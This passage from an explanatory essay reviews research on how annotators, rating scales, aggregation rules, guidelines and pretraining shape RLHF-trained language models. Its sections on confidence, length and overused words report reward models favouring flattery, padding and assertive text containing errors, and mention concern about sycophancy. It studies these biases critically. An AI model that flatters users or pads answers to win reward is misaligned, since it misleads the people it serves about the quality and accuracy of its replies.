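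The way the models were scored could also explain the result. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses, but the experts' standard may be closer to one group's than another's. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the models they tested matched the ratings of White, college-educated annotators best. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users than it did to GPT-4o-mini. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of annotators changes a model, but much weaker evidence about which group's feedback makes it better.

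### Five points or two

Ali and colleagues tested the rating scale by training models on five-point, three-point and two-point versions of the toxicity ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five-point version lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the same models before training, the three-point version by 0.225 and the two-point version by 0.198. The paper's claim that five points are 22% more effective than two is based on a difference of 0.044.

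A finer scale preserves more of an annotator's judgement. If someone would give the warm reply a 5 and the blunt one a 4, a two-point scale records both as acceptable and loses the preference. Such ties are also likely to leave fewer pairs for DPO, the training method in this experiment.

The amount of data may therefore explain part of the advantage. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating, while the three-point version kept them and did nearly as well as the five-point one. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training pairs each version produced. They made the two-point version by merging categories after collecting the ratings, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail that people had already given. People asked a yes-or-no question might answer differently, or answer more questions in the same time.

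### What happens to disagreement

About three people had rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements, again measuring how much training lowered toxicity compared with the untrained model.

| Rule | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating as a separate example | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
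| Use the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

The study's most striking claim is that preserving disagreement is 53% more effective than majority voting (0.242 versus 0.158). The paper concludes that disagreement carries a "meaningful signal" and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But the conditions also differed in size, since keeping every rating gives 5,475 examples and keeping one label per response gives at most 1,761. Requiring unanimity would have left only about 260, which could alone explain that rule's poor result. The researchers did not test a dataset that preserved disagreement but was cut to a matching size.

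Averaging leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, yet it did far better than majority voting and about as well as keeping every label. The number of labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result also weakens the claim about disagreement, because both methods hide it.

Majority voting probably did badly because three raters choosing among five possible ratings often produce no majority. If they give 5, 4 and 1, for example, the ratings tie, and the researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases, majority voting amounts to using one person's rating, and those two methods had similar results. Averaging uses all three ratings. Majority voting is therefore a poor choice when a few people use a fine scale. With 25 raters, or with only two options, it would waste less information and might compare much better.

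Most developers want lower toxicity, so an aggregation rule that uses more information should help them achieve it. There is no such shared goal for choosing between the warm and the blunt reply, so the aggregation rule determines whose preference wins. The experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on every rating serves minorities better.

### What the guidelines ask for

Guidelines tell annotators which quality to judge, and Ali and colleagues also tested how that choice affects the model. Training on ratings of toxicity lowered toxicity by 0.243, while training on the same people's ratings of emotional awareness lowered it by about 0.15. Training on both sets of ratings lowered it by 0.159, about the same as emotional awareness alone. A developer who adds a second goal to the guidelines may therefore reduce progress on the first.

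The effect was not equally strong in both directions. Emotional awareness improved by 0.083 when the models learned from emotional awareness ratings and by 0.068 when they learned from toxicity ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the two qualities overlap or GPT-4o-mini treats politeness as a sign of awareness. Participants distinguished the two qualities to some extent, rating about a fifth of the emotionally aware responses as toxic.

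The order in which the guidelines rank qualities should matter as much as which qualities they list. InstructGPT would probably have refused more requests if OpenAI had trained it under the stricter priorities of its final evaluation. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not report training such a model.

Developers can also use guidelines to ask annotators to set aside the company's priorities. Meta told Community Alignment's annotators to rely "solely on your own opinion" and to ignore what the company might value. In Coyne's terms, these annotators provided evidence of their own views, while NVIDIA's annotators extended the designers' judgement because they had to follow a fixed order of priorities.

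### Confidence, length and favourite words

Annotators can also reward qualities that no guideline mentions. Checking every fact in a long response is slow, and annotators can easily mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by having models write with varying assertiveness. Annotators underestimated the number of factual errors in the more assertive text. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Both findings come from models that are now several generations old.

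Length has a similar appeal because a longer response looks more thorough. As described earlier, NVIDIA's English reward model did much worse when the wrong response was the longer one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined length together with heavy formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers made pairs of responses in which one response exaggerated one of these features. Reward models favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices often differed from people's. The human labels in the training data leaned slightly against these features. Reward models can therefore favour padding more than their annotators did, and better annotators alone wouldn't correct this.

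Even single words can affect which text people prefer. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward identified words that Meta's Llama model might have come to favour through human feedback, then recreated the feedback task with pairs of texts that did or didn't contain them. Participants systematically preferred the versions with the overused words. This makes human feedback a credible cause of the overuse, but the link between these participants' choices and Llama's vocabulary is inferred.

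A harmless preference can become irritating when it is repeated across many responses. Someone who sees "delve" once may find it slightly more polished than "look". A reward model that learns this preference applies it to every response, and further training can make the language model overuse the word. Annotators who judge one text at a time have no way to object to the repetition.

### Teaching people how to choose

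The interface and the training annotators receive can also change what they choose without changing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Every method of training a model on human feedback assumes a rule linking what people want to what they choose. If people follow a different rule, the method will infer their preferences incorrectly.

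Researchers have compared two rules for how people choose between clips of an agent's behaviour. People might prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward, or the one in which its decisions are closer to the best possible. The rules conflict when the agent in one clip makes a good decision that hasn't yet led to reward, while the agent in the other collects more. A person who follows the second rule will choose the clip with the good decision, and an algorithm based on the first will infer that the person dislikes the outcome in the other clip.

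In three studies with human participants, researchers tried to bring people's choices closer to an intended rule by showing them the quantities behind it, training them to follow it, or rewording the question. Each method brought the choices significantly closer to the rule, and the reward functions learned from those choices better matched the intended goal. The tasks were simple, the researchers knew the goal in advance, and no one trained a chatbot on the results. Still, the studies show that the wording of a question can change the data even when people's underlying preferences stay the same.

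For chatbots, the equivalent of the two rules might be asking annotators which reply the user would enjoy more or asking which would lead to a better presentation. Annotators could choose the warm reply when asked the first question but not the second. Developers who worry about sycophancy have reason to prefer the second question, although annotators would have to guess at the answer.

An interface can also affect who takes part, and therefore whose values the dataset contains. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that annotators over 55 struggled so much with the annotation tool that they needed live help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. In the full dataset, people over 55 made up only 4% of annotators in India and 12% in the United States. Annotators also had to read the instructions and write their explanations in English, whatever language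 they were judging, so the vendor screened out people without some English.

### Values that were there before the feedback

A model's values may also come from its pretraining, the initial training on web text, or from the developer's own choices. A reward model is usually a modified language model, so it can have leanings before it is trained on any human judgements.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

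The pattern held more broadly, though the difference was one of degree. Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about communion, such as "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Llama-based models included two about agency and between three and four about communion, compared with none about agency and five about communion for Gemma-based models.

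To trace the source, the researchers examined the language models themselves. In the ideal case described earlier, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Running this backwards, the difference between any two language models defines an implied reward, β × log(q/p), plus a constant for each prompt. Here p and q are the probabilities the two models give to the same word. Very rare words can produce huge ratios that never affect what anyone reads, so the researchers weighted each word by how often the models would use it:

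score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

A word whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35, while one that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores only 0.0002, despite its much larger ratio. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 words and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the researchers tried. Using the models' word probabilities directly, they found the same split between agency and communion in versions that had received only pretraining, so later feedback can't have created it.

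Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between them narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking before it closed. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 seemed necessary to overcome most of it. Even at that size, reward models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from those based on the other two. Many public preference datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, are smaller than this.

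This is strong evidence that identical feedback can produce different reward models, but it is less clear how much users would notice. The researchers did not train chatbots with their reward models, and their tests relied on one-word answers to unusual questions. Annotators had probably seen few comparisons that involved love or freedom. Feedback may have more influence on qualities that come up in almost every comparison, such as length and tone.

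The choices developers make after pretraining and before preference training can matter even more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models as they were trained first to imitate example answers and then on preferences. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

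Imitation changed the models quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model learned neutrality from WildChat because the answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a developer who trains on those conversations copies OpenAI's decisions about how to handle controversial subjects without consulting any annotators.

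The paper concludes that preference training usually changes these values little, because the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets express nearly the same ones. However, some of its own results show substantial changes. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 points with PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT) and 27 points with a simplified relative of DPO. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's preferences, so the test also provides little evidence about human annotators in particular.

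The algorithm also mattered in Ali and colleagues' experiments. With the same combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020. So two developers who buy identical data could end up with noticeably different models.

Bhatia and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses took clearly different stances, and preference training on it reshaped the models' values. This fits Meta's finding that training works much better on varied candidate responses. If the responses all express the same values, annotators can do little to change a model's existing values, whoever the annotators are.
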